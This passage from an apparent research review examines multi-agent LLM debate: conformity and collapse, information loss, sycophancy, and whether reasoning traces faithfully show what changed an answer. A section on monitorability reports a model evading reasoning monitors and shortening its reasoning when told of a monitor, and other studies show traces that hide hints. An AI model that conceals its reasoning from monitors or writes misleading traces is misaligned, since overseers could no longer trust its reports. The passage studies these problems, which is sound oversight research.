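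$$E \to O^0 \to O^1 \to O^2 \to \cdots$$

and a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, gives

$$I(E; O^{t+1}) \le I(E; O^t).$$

Rewriting a text without looking at the source can't restore a detail that the text has lost. For example, if several agents read a contract once and then debate from their own summaries, they can't recover a clause that none of the summaries mentioned.

The inequality is sound, but the standard debate protocol often doesn't meet its main condition. The protocol's formula includes the question $q$ in every round's prompt. When the evidence is in the question, as with the code of `last_n`, the agents can reread it each round, so the chain no longer holds. Shin states that the theorem doesn't cover debates that supply the evidence again in each round. Many ordinary debates about maths, code and exam questions do this.

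The theorem's conditions also include shared model weights and symmetric treatment of the agents, but the inequality holds without either. The same limit therefore applies to different models that never return to the source. However, different models may extract more from the source in Round 0, and an agent can always contribute general knowledge from its training.

A round that merges different outputs into one, as a vote does, can keep all the information they held about the evidence, so Shin's further claim that it always loses some is too strong. Suppose the output consists of one fact from the evidence and the result of a coin toss. If the next round drops the coin toss, it merges two possible outputs into one without losing anything about the evidence.

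An agent can preserve information about the evidence without reasoning well about it. Copying out the gem problem preserves all of its information but doesn't answer it, whereas the reply "595" preserves much less and is what the user wanted. A debate can therefore lose information about the evidence while its answers improve. The calculations and counterexamples that count as new to an agent are useful for the same reason, even though they add no information about the question.

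A second theorem states that information about the evidence can't decrease if each round keeps the earlier output and adds material taken from the evidence. This is true, but keeping the earlier output is enough to guarantee it, since adding irrelevant text to a complete transcript wouldn't remove information either. So part of the contrast between the two theorems comes from whether a system keeps its old messages, which any debate can do.

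Shin tested the idea with GPT-4o on 300 scientific claims that came with evidence from research abstracts. A support score splits each response into single claims and measures how well the evidence backs them, from 0 to 1. These are some of the 16 conditions:

| Method | Accuracy | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 58.8% | 0.349 |
| Debate (SocraSynth) | 48.1% | 0.213 |
| Debate with retrieved evidence | 49.4% | 0.204 |
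| Debate (DebateCV) | 51.7% | 0.200 |
| Debate that returns only a vote | 53.6% | 0.006 |
| Self-questioning without new evidence | 35.3% | 0.308 |
| Questioning that rereads the evidence | 48.2% | 0.343 |

The debates produced text that was less well supported by the evidence than a single answer. Shin stresses that DebateCV kept 88% of the single answer's accuracy while its support score fell by 43%, but accuracy still fell by seven percentage points. The score of 0.006 is mostly due to the output in that condition being a short verdict with no reasoning, which left almost nothing to compare with the evidence.

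The table only weakly supports the theorem as the explanation. Self-questioning also received no new evidence, yet it kept most of the support score. Something else about the debates probably caused much of their decline, such as agents replying to each other's points instead of discussing the abstracts. Adding retrieved evidence to the debate didn't help. The method that reread the evidence had a support score close to that of a single answer, but its accuracy was more than ten points lower.

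The support scores from individual rounds fit the theorem somewhat better. In the SocraSynth debates, the average score fell from 0.156 in the first round to 0.125 in the fourth, then rose slightly to 0.131 in the fifth. As Shin acknowledges, the score doesn't measure mutual information, so these changes don't test the inequality directly. A cleaner experiment would run the same debate twice, once with the evidence in every prompt and once with it only in the first, and label the flips in both.

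## Whether the written reasoning shows what changed the answer

An agent can adopt the majority's answer and then look for a reason. If the reason it writes is new, true and relevant, the flip counts as grounded, even though the reason played no part in the decision.

In the version of the `last_n` debate with three votes for "fail", Agent D might settle on "fail" as soon as it sees the votes. It then needs an argument against the function to explain its new verdict, and a capable model will quickly notice that `items[-0:]` returns the whole list. Its message then looks exactly like one from an agent persuaded by the failing call. A reason found after the verdict changed passes the check most easily when the majority is right, because a true reason exists.

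The open question is faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reports what determined the answer. Reading the trace more closely can't establish this, because a faithful trace and an unfaithful one may match word for word. A researcher has to change something the agent reads or writes and see whether the answer changes.

### Forcing an answer before the agent reasons

Arnesh Batra and colleagues did this in *Who Convinced Whom?*, which appeared in October 2026. They used three small open models and 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety. Three copies of one model answered alone and then revised three times. The no-peer control, called reflection, had the same number of rounds. The test itself works like this:

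1. Select every response in which an agent changed its answer, in the debates and in reflection.
2. Restore everything the agent had read at that point, and delete all the reasoning it went on to write.
3. Add the opening of the answer line, so that the model's next token has to be an option letter.
4. Compare the most probable letter with the answer the agent eventually gave.

If the two match, the new answer was already there before the agent had written a word. The share of flips that match was much higher in debate:

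| Model | Debate | Reflection | Average difference on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 40.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 15.6 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 35.9 points |

The last column covers only questions on which agents changed their answers in both conditions.

For about two thirds of Qwen's debate flips, then, the reasoning that followed was probably not how the agent reached its new answer. For Llama and Gemma the share was around half, which leaves many flips in which the writing may have mattered. Agents that went on to keep their answer already gave it as their forced answer 97% to 99% of the time, so the forced answer doesn't simply repeat what the peers wrote. But even with all of the reasoning restored, the forced answer matched the new answer in only 86.8% of Llama's debate flips, so Llama's 52.4% may be too low.

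Two further controls, on Qwen only, put other text where the agent's reasoning would have been:

| Text before the forced answer | Debate | Reflection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 22.3% | 43.1 points |
| Neutral filler of the same length | 62.9% | 15.6% | 47.3 points |
| The model's reasoning about another question | 52.6% | 48.0% | 4.6 points |

The filler, which repeated the sentence "Let me work through this carefully," barely changed the result, so the number of words before the answer is not what matters.

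The other control, unrelated reasoning, is harder to interpret. Batra and colleagues stress that it nearly closes the gap, but it does so mainly by raising the reflection figure, by 25.7 points. The debate figure fell by only 12.8 points, and more than half of the debate flips were still recoverable. One possible explanation is that a reflecting agent sees only its own previous answer and tends to repeat it when forced to reply at once, and that unrelated text weakens this tendency. If so, the 22.3% is partly a product of the test, and the debate figure is better evidence than the gap.

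### Which part of the message moved the agent

Batra and colleagues also measured how far each part of a peer's message shifts an agent. If the agent's previous answer was $X$ and the peer's is $Y$, the adoption margin is

$$m = \ln p(Y) - \ln p(X),$$

and an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds of the peer's answer against the agent's own. On Qwen, the peer's final answer line alone raised the margin by 0.59, the reasoning without that line by 1.31, and the full message by 1.95. In terms of odds, these are factors of 1.8, 3.7 and 7.0. Reasoning accounts for 69% of the two separate effects added together, and for 60% on Gemma.

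This seems to contradict Shu's panel, where reasons added little, but those judges saw only short excerpts. Deleting the answer line also doesn't hide the answer. An argument that `last_n(items, 0)` returns too much implies the verdict "fail", so some of the 1.31 is the effect of that verdict.

The apparent author also matters. When the researchers swapped an agent's previous response with a peer's but left the labels in place, the margin moved toward the text now labelled as the agent's own by 0.75 on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma. The smallest of these shifts doubles the odds and the largest nearly quadruples them. Moving a response elsewhere in the prompt changed the margin by at most about 0.03. All the agents were copies of one model, so the label gave no reason to trust one text more than the other.

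Another experiment described the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. These are the changes in the margin:

| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary person to professor | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| From poor to strong track record | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| From no description to professor with a poor record | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

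A track record is evidence about whether a peer is right, and all three models gave it more weight than a title. The peers' influence therefore seems to come partly from sensible weighting and partly from reactions to uninformative labels.

Debate made the group agree on wrong answers more often and improved its accuracy only a little. Compared with a vote on the Round 0 answers, three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points on both Qwen (from 88.0% to 89.2%) and Gemma. Llama's gain of half a point could be chance. Unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than after reflection, at 9.8% against 6.6% on Qwen and 19.2% against 11.8% on Llama. On Gemma, the rate was 3.6 points higher after debate. When the Round 0 majority was wrong, debating agents ended up unanimous on that same wrong answer 76% of the time on both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% on Qwen and 43% on Llama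 after reflection.

After twelve rounds on questions that started with a split vote, three debating agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in reflection. The low debate figure follows almost directly from the near-unanimity of the debating groups.

### Settling early for a good reason

A forced answer shows when an agent decided, but not whether it decided well. Suppose agent D reads an argument that `last_n([4, 7, 9], 0)` returns the whole list. Confirming this takes one step, which a model may well complete while reading. D would then answer "fail" before writing anything, and the test would count its change of answer as settled early. Yet the argument persuaded D, and the explanation it then writes may be accurate.

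Models often settle on an answer early even without peers. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) recovered DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS's final answers to ordinary exam questions from the start of their reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the answer could be recovered only after the models had written more. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) lists several other studies that found answers in a model's activations before the reasoning text. An early answer may therefore mean only that the question, or the peer's point, was easy to check.

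The breakdown by subject fits both readings. On Qwen, every debate flip on questions of verifiable knowledge was settled early, where the agent may have recognised a fact. But 75% to 78% of the flips on ethical frameworks and moral trade-offs were also settled early, and the trade-offs have no correct answer to recognise.

To separate the two readings, a researcher could keep the peer's verdict and label the same, vary only the argument, and force the answer before the agent writes. For `last_n`, each version of the peer's message would end in "fail":

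| Argument for "fail" | Quality |
|---|---|
| `last_n([4, 7, 9], 0)` returns `[4, 7, 9]` | True, and decisive |
| `last_n([4, 7, 9], 2)` returns `[4, 7]` | False, since it returns `[7, 9]` |
| The function looks wrong when examined closely | Filler |

If D settles on "fail" about equally often in all three versions, it is following the verdict. If it does so mainly after the true argument, it is evaluating what it reads. If it does so often after both the true and the false argument, but not after filler, anything resembling an argument is enough to persuade it. The experiment needs many questions, including some on which the peer's verdict is wrong, because an agent that already suspects the right answer will accept a bad argument for it more readily.

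### Reasoning that reduces sycophancy and sometimes hides it

Even if many answers are settled before the writing starts, asking for reasoning can still help. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, gave six models about 3,000 questions with a correct answer and about 3,000 without one. Some prompts added that the user, or a Stanford professor, favoured an option the model had not chosen. The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer for the professor's wrong one:

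| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Claude is an exception that the paper's summary does not mention. On questions with a correct answer, reasoning made it more sycophantic under both cues, whether its original answer was right or wrong. All six models are now old, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size.

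When a model did give in after reasoning, it tended to write reasoning that disguised why. On questions with a correct answer, the most common pattern was reasoning that supported another answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded in favour of the suggested one. Calculation errors and invented facts were rarer. Checking each reason would catch many of these cases. On questions without a correct answer, the models mostly wrote one-sided arguments that left out the drawbacks of the suggested option. Every reason in such an argument may be true, so a check for false or irrelevant reasons would not catch it.

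Length, vocabulary, sentence structure and sentiment hardly changed under the cues, so style gives little warning of their influence. Resisting a suggestion was no more visible in the traces than following one. When reasoning kept a model from accepting a suggestion it would otherwise have accepted, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion.

Feng and colleagues also tracked the three open models' internal preference between the two answers and concluded that sycophancy develops during the reasoning instead of being fixed beforehand. This appears to conflict with the forced answers in debates, but the two findings are compatible if models settle some answers while reading and others while writing. In two of Feng and colleagues' four groups, the model gave one answer directly and the other after reasoning, so its preference had to change at some point. In a third group, the model gave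 the suggested answer both with and without reasoning, and its preference for that answer grew as it wrote. Those cases resemble the debate flips that were settled early.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

Other studies plant a cue and check whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a supposed answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

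How often the reasoning acknowledges the professor's opinion, the hint most like peer pressure, depends almost entirely on how acknowledgments are counted. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the reasoning relied on the hint, found an acknowledgment in 53.9% of those cases. A second method, which searched for set phrases and sent only the unclear cases to other models, found one in 97.3%. The reasoning evidently mentions the professor much more often than it presents the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

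Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used nearly the same cases to compare the model's separate thinking text with its visible answer text:

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Answer text only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The messages that peers read in a debate correspond to the answer text, so a checker with only those messages could miss more than half of such influences. The gap between thinking text and answer text varies widely across models. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its answer text, although hint-related words appeared in 93.0% of its thinking texts. For Qwen3.5-27B, such words appeared in the thinking text but not the answer text in only 19.6% of cases.

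Some of the 55.4% is probably due to the length of the thinking texts. They typically ran to thousands of tokens, and the search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". Counting the same words in runs without a hint would show how many matches are accidental. Results were also better for the professor hint than for the other hints, with "professor", "expert" or "authority" appearing in both texts in 58.8% of cases and in neither in only 2.4%.

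### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these studies mistake incomplete traces for unfaithful ones. A trace compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it can describe part of that computation accurately and still leave out the hint. The paper offers three kinds of evidence.

One test took traces that never mentioned the hint and replaced them with three dots. If the answer then changes, the trace had affected it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model.

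They also sampled many traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached about 90% for Gemma-3-4B at $k = 16$, but stayed below 50% for the two small Llama models. If traces were independent, a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each one would be enough to produce the Gemma result, since $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 89\%$. At that rate, someone who reads a single trace would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

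The best evidence comes from mixing prompts and traces. Let $x$ be the plain question and $c$ the trace the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint. With $p$ for the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the model sees the hint but keeps its old trace. The indirect effect is the change when the model doesn't see the hint but its old trace is replaced with one written under the hint's influence. Suppose the hinted answer's probability starts at 10%, rises to 40% with the hint and the old trace, and rises to 35% with the new trace and no hint. The direct effect is then 30 points and the indirect effect is 25. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly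 above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the traces did not mention the professor.

So a trace can help produce an answer without mentioning what prompted it. But a trace that states its conclusion will make that answer more likely, however poor the reasoning is. A stricter test would delete the conclusion first. The method can also be applied to debate, with the peers' messages in place of the hint. If agent D keeps "fail" when it sees its new reasoning but not its peers' messages, the reasoning can support the verdict on its own, though this does not show that D needed the reasoning to reach it.

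### Newer models and the effects of training

Whether a trace is faithful is a separate question from whether it is useful to a monitor, though the two are related. *Monitoring Monitorability* scores usefulness by multiplying the share of bad behavior that a monitor catches by the share of harmless behavior it clears. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites evaluations that found most frontier models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

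OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model's reasoning is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. Under adversarial instructions, it can sometimes evade monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also rates Astra as better aligned than Sol, so less informative reasoning need not mean worse behavior. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the model's reasoning.

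Monitoring can also change the text it is meant to examine. According to the system card, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, merely telling Astra about a monitor can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. A debate prompt that warns agents that their reasons will be checked might have a similar effect, though nobody appears to have tested this.

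Training can reduce how much reasoning traces reveal, and it can also restore some of what was lost. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. It saw no clear loss of monitorability, but expects one if such pressure is strong enough. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which lowered a judge's rating of its traces on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then rewarded traces that raised the probability of the model's own output more than other traces for the same question did. This recovered 56% of the loss in rating and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens.

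In a second experiment, on a small coding model whose traces had stopped revealing failed solutions, the share of failures that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, so it still missed most of them. The reward favours traces that predict the output, but a trace can predict "fail" perfectly without mentioning that three peers voted for it. Anwar and colleagues report that faithfulness scores improved along with the gains, but they did not test debates.

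### Tests that don't take the trace at its word

A designer who wants to know what changed an agent's answer can intervene on the debate itself. The tests differ in the access they require:

| Test | What changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited reason | One statement in the peers' messages | Saved prompts that the tester can edit and resend |
| Swap the source label | The stated author of a message | The same |
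| Force an early answer | The agent answers before it reasons | Control over the start of the agent's response |
| Mix prompts and traces | The peers' messages or the new trace disappear | The same, plus the probabilities of the options |
| Block the message internally | The model can't use the peer's text | The model's weights |

The most direct way to test a grounded label is to remove the cited reason. If D cites the failing call from A's message, the tester deletes that call from every message, leaves all the verdicts in place and reruns D from its saved Round 0 answer. If D still changes to "fail" as often as it did with the call included, the change didn't depend on the peers supplying that reason. A control version should instead delete an unrelated sentence of similar length, because any edit may alter the result.

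The result of the rerun can be misleading because D may find the failing call by itself, which the new trace would show. D may also have had two good reasons, either of which was enough, so the tester should remove them separately and then together. If D found the reason without help in the original run, there is no peer message to edit, so the tester has to cut the statement from D's own reasoning and let D continue from there. This requires control over D's response.

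This test is better suited to auditing a debate system than to judging one debate, because chance variation means that judging a single flip takes many reruns. With 20 reruns of each version, or 40 calls in total, the flip rates have to differ by about 30 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Rerunning each version once for each of 400 flips can detect an average difference of about 7 points.

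To test the effect of the source label, swapping "you" and "another agent" is cleaner than adding a title or a track record, since agents may have good reason to trust a reliable source. Neither this test nor removing a reason requires the model's thinking text, which matters for closed models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May that OpenAI's interface returned only reasoning summaries, while Anthropic's could return full text or a summary, though some models omitted it by default.

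Forcing an early answer is simple with an open model. With a closed model, the tester can ask for a single letter and switch off reasoning where the provider allows it, but this changes the prompt and may change the answer. Repeating the test after every step of a long reasoning trace takes many extra runs. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) replaces these runs with a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The classifier detected the point of decision in more than 90% of traces in most settings.

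Such classifiers need a control, because the activations reflect the topic. When Batra and colleagues trained theirs on shuffled labels, some could still tell moral questions from factual ones almost perfectly. Blocking a message inside the network can miss part of its effect. The block removed the whole effect of the peers' messages in Llama and Gemma, but only 80% of it in Qwen, because most of Qwen's layers pass information along a route that the block doesn't reach.

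## Choosing to stop, continue, restore the first vote or escalate

Once a debate looks suspect, the system can run another round, return the current vote, go back to the Round 0 vote, or bring in outside help, such as a test or a person. Another round is worth running only if it is likely to improve the answer.

### What another round is worth

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models each agent as a set of weights, one per answer option. An agent's belief in an option is that option's share of the total weight, and the agent votes for each option with that probability. It then reads everyone's votes, including its own, and adds 1 to an option's weight for each vote the option received.

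Suppose $N$ identical agents each have total weight $S$ and belief $p$ in the correct answer. On average $Np$ of their votes are correct, so the expected belief after an exchange is

$$\frac{Sp + Np}{S + N} = p.$$

The agents' belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that any single exchange can raise or lower it, but the average change is zero.

Take five agents and two options, with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on the wrong one, so that each agent starts with a belief of 60%. These are the possible results of one exchange:

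| Correct votes in Round 0 | Probability | Belief after the exchange | Chance of a correct majority in Round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% | 94.2% |
| **Average** | | **60%** | **66.7%** |

The same holds for any stopping rule with a cap on the number of rounds. Let $\tau$ be the round in which the debate stops and $T$ the cap. The final belief is the initial belief plus every update made before the stop:

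$$p_\tau = p_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf 1\{\tau \ge t\}\,(p_t - p_{t-1}).$$

If the rule must allow or block each update before its outcome is known, each term has an expected value of zero, so $E[p_\tau] = p_0$. In this model, a stopping rule can save calls, but the timing of the stop can't make the agents better informed.

If a stopping rule depends on the current votes, the result applies to the belief after the next update, because those votes determine that update. The votes themselves can be slightly more accurate. For example, if the five agents stop when Round 0 is unanimous and otherwise return their Round 1 votes, the returned votes are correct 61.2% of the time, although the belief still averages 60% once it includes the votes that triggered the stop. The extra 1.2 points come from using unanimity as a filter, which would also work on repeated votes without any discussion.

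The majority's accuracy can change even when the average belief doesn't. In the example it falls from 68.3% in Round 0 to 66.7% in Round 1, because a rise in belief from 60% to 70% adds 15.4 points to the majority's accuracy, while a fall to 50% removes 18.3. For agents that start at 40%, a rise in belief changes the majority's accuracy more than an equal fall does, so one exchange raises it from 31.7% to 33.3%.

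The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents in a ring that read only their neighbours can violate it. If the agents differ but all read one another, their individual beliefs may drift, but their pooled belief stays neutral as long as they start with the same total weight. The model also leaves out arguments. In it, a message showing that `last_n` fails on `n = 0` has the same effect as a bare vote for "fail", so the theorem can't rule out that good reasons improve a debate.

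The experiments show mostly flat individual accuracy across rounds. Voting did better than debate on average over seven benchmarks:

| Five agents, average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on Round 0 answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Some results don't look neutral. On arithmetic, the accuracy of the Qwen agents' vote fell from 99% in Round 0 to 67% after three rounds, below a single agent's 81%, so the debate probably did real harm. On medical questions, debate scored slightly higher than the vote.

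### Making correct answers count for more

Another round can be expected to help only if correct answers influence the agents more than wrong ones do. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme case by using the answer key to stop agents from changing a correct answer. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate. Without the key, accuracy was 75.2% when agents that agreed with the previous majority kept their answers, and 75.8% when agents adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both methods beat ordinary debate but not the Round 0 vote.

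A confidence score can have a similar effect. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that if agents give more weight to confident peers, and confidence goes with being right, the expected belief in the correct answer rises. Confidence is a doubtful signal in practice, though, because it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones in the debates Pitre and colleagues ran. Using more diverse agents instead raises the chance of success at the start. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the upward drift comes from training agents to criticise what they read, provided their criticism favours the correct answer.

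*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts a debate only when it seems likely to help. A leader agent first answers alone, and the system returns that answer if the model assigned its words a high probability. Otherwise, a peer challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still low, another peer offers support, and an expert agent may follow. The method used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.

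Their lower bound on the gain in accuracy is a product of three numbers:

$$P(\text{leader unsure}) \times \rho \times \delta,$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that a consulted peer has the correct answer and $\delta$ is the accuracy gained from reading it. If the leader is unsure on 20% of questions, $\rho$ is 50% and $\delta$ is 10 points, the gain is at least one point. The bound assumes that reading a correct answer helps, and that the leader does no worse when no peer is right. Conformity undermines the second assumption.

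### When agreement drowns out the question

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, describe how repeated answers can outweigh the question itself. In their model, an agent infers an underlying concept $\theta$ from the question $x$ and the peers' responses $z_j$, then writes a response that fits the concept. The weight of each concept is proportional to

$$P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

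The product counts every response as separate evidence, even if the peers all repeat one mistake. Suppose the code of `last_n` favours "fail" by 10 to 1, but each message for "pass" is twice as likely if the function is correct as if it is wrong. After three such messages the odds still favour "fail" by 10 to 8, but a fourth changes them to 16 to 10 for "pass".

Estornell and Liu prove that as similar responses accumulate, the concept they share eventually becomes the only thing that determines the next answer. With enough copies of one model, another round almost never changes the concept the agents find most likely. Both results describe what happens as the number of responses grows without limit, so they don't show how strong the effect is with three or five agents. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception.

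This is a good argument against running more rounds among copies, but a weaker one for restoring the first vote, because the Round 0 vote is also wrong if most agents overlook that `-0` equals `0`.

Estornell and Liu instead change what the agents read. Before each round, diversity pruning keeps the responses that differ most, and quality pruning keeps those closest in meaning to the question. A third method is to find misconceptions in the responses and try to refute them. All three improved debate on four benchmarks. The proof for diversity pruning covers cases in which at least half the agents share a misconception. When the majority is right, the same pruning would tend to remove correct answers because they are similar.

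### The cost of restoring every first vote

Ignoring the debate and returning the Round 0 majority avoids collapse, but it also discards every correction. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, count both in what they call a transition ledger. In one small example, GLM-4.6 agents debated 200 questions, and accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5% because five corrections nearly offset six collapses.

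Li and colleagues' main dataset covers 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro exam questions, each with three copies of one model and three exchanges, and contains 253 collapses. Li and colleagues replayed the 6,525 debates that used locally run models, returning the first vote every time. This prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, a net loss of 553 correct answers, or 8.5 percentage points of accuracy.

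Someone who considers a collapse worse than a lost correction can give it a higher weight $w$. Restoring every first vote then breaks even when

$$251\,w = 804, \qquad w \approx 3.2.$$

The policy still loses at a weight of 2 but wins at 4. A weight above 3 is hard to justify for most uses, because in both cases the system returns a wrong answer when it could have returned a right one. A higher weight might make sense if people had already acted on the first vote and it was hard to reverse course.

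The average also hides large differences between models. The last two columns follow from the counts in the ledger:

| Model | Debates | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost | Break-even weight | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 86 | 98 | 1.1 | −0.6 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 112 | 174 | 1.6 | −2.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 50 | 461 | 9.2 | −19.0 points |
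| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 3 | 71 | 23.7 | −34.0 points |
| **All four** | **6,525** | **251** | **804** | **3.2** | **−8.5 points** |

More than half of the lost corrections come from Qwen3-4B. Without that model, the break-even weight drops to 1.7 and the loss to 3.3 points. For Llama, a mild preference for avoiding collapses would justify restoring the first vote. A designer should therefore calculate the ratio for the models in use rather than rely on 3.2.

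### Restoring only the risky debates

A more selective rule, or gate, would restore the first vote only when a collapse seems likely. To build one, Li and colleagues tested agents before the debate. They challenged an agent's answer with eight counterarguments of varying strength, half of them attributed to two other agents, and recorded how often the answer changed. A classifier turned these rates into a risk score. The team chose the threshold that maximised the net gain on three models, then applied it to the fourth.

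On the three training models, no threshold low enough to restore any votes produced a gain. The selected gate therefore never restored a vote, so it prevented no collapses and lost no corrections. Even thresholds chosen with hindsight on the test model gained at most 0.15 points. A cruder rule, which restored the first vote whenever the average rate of change reached 70%, prevented 97 collapses but lost 280 corrections.

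Signals from the debate itself predict collapse better. Of the 253 collapses, 149 began in the first exchange, and adding data from that exchange raised a classifier's AUC from 0.669 to 0.768. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen collapse a higher risk score than a randomly chosen debate that didn't collapse. But early disagreement also precedes corrections, so instability alone doesn't show whether to restore the first vote.

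On a separate set of 1,255 debates with more collapses, restoring votes did help slightly:

| Rule | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost | Net gain | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore if the majority changes in Round 1 | 74 | 56 | 18 | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.3) |
| Learned rule based on Round 1 | 59 | 42 | 17 | +1.4 points (−0.3 to +3.0) |
| Restore every first vote | 129 | 97 | 32 | +2.5 points (−0.2 to +5.1) |

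All three intervals include zero. Restoring every vote gained more than either gate, so the benefit came from the mix of debates rather than from identifying the bad ones. All the collapses occurred in four of the seven sources. On the other three, the rule based on a changed majority prevented no collapses and lost seven corrections.

### Peers compared with private revision

The ledger compares the end of a debate with its start, so the 804 corrections include any that the agents would have made alone. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues started from the same Round 0 answers and compared peer debate with a control in which agents revised privately, without peers.

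Across twelve combinations of model and benchmark, with 2,000 questions each, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when every tied vote counted as wrong. If a tie between two answers, one of them correct, instead counts as half correct, the average result of a coin toss, the difference ranges from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points in favour of private revision. Much of the peers' contribution was therefore to settle ties, which a random choice could partly do without a debate.

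Models that reason at length before answering also produced fewer correct answers with private revision than with debate in all eleven settings, and the gap was clear in seven. More reasoning made both collapses and corrections rarer but eliminated neither. When gpt-oss-20b went from low to medium effort, collapses fell from 43 to 33 and corrections from 78 to 49 across 2,000 questions.

Several differences help to explain why other studies found no gain for the group:

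- **The baseline.** Hao and colleagues also found a gain over Round 0, but none over reconsidering alone.
- **Room for improvement.** The Round 0 majority was right on about half the questions for Llama-3.1-8B and 45% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 76% for the GPT-4o agents of Hao and colleagues. Weaker groups have more wrong majorities to correct.
- **Panel size and ties.** Three agents facing ten options can easily give three different answers. In their main analysis, Li and colleagues break such ties alphabetically, so a group that starts with A, C and D counts as having chosen A. If it later settles on D and D is right, the ledger records a correction, although there was no majority to correct. Choi and colleagues used five agents, whose first vote is stronger.

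The tie rule can change the measured gain from debate a lot. In three small tests with mixed models, Li and colleagues found that debate produced net gains of 14, 6 and 0 questions out of 200. When they treated initial ties as undecided, the gains were 22, 8 and 7.

### Suppressing influence or overruling the majority

Another option is to let the debate run but make agents less willing to follow their peers. Hao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, using only information available at Round 0, and gave the fifth with the highest predicted susceptibility a prompt encouraging independence. Among those agents, the share that changed from right to wrong fell by 1.4 points, but the share that changed from wrong to right fell by 2.1. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points (95% interval −3.5 to +2.0).

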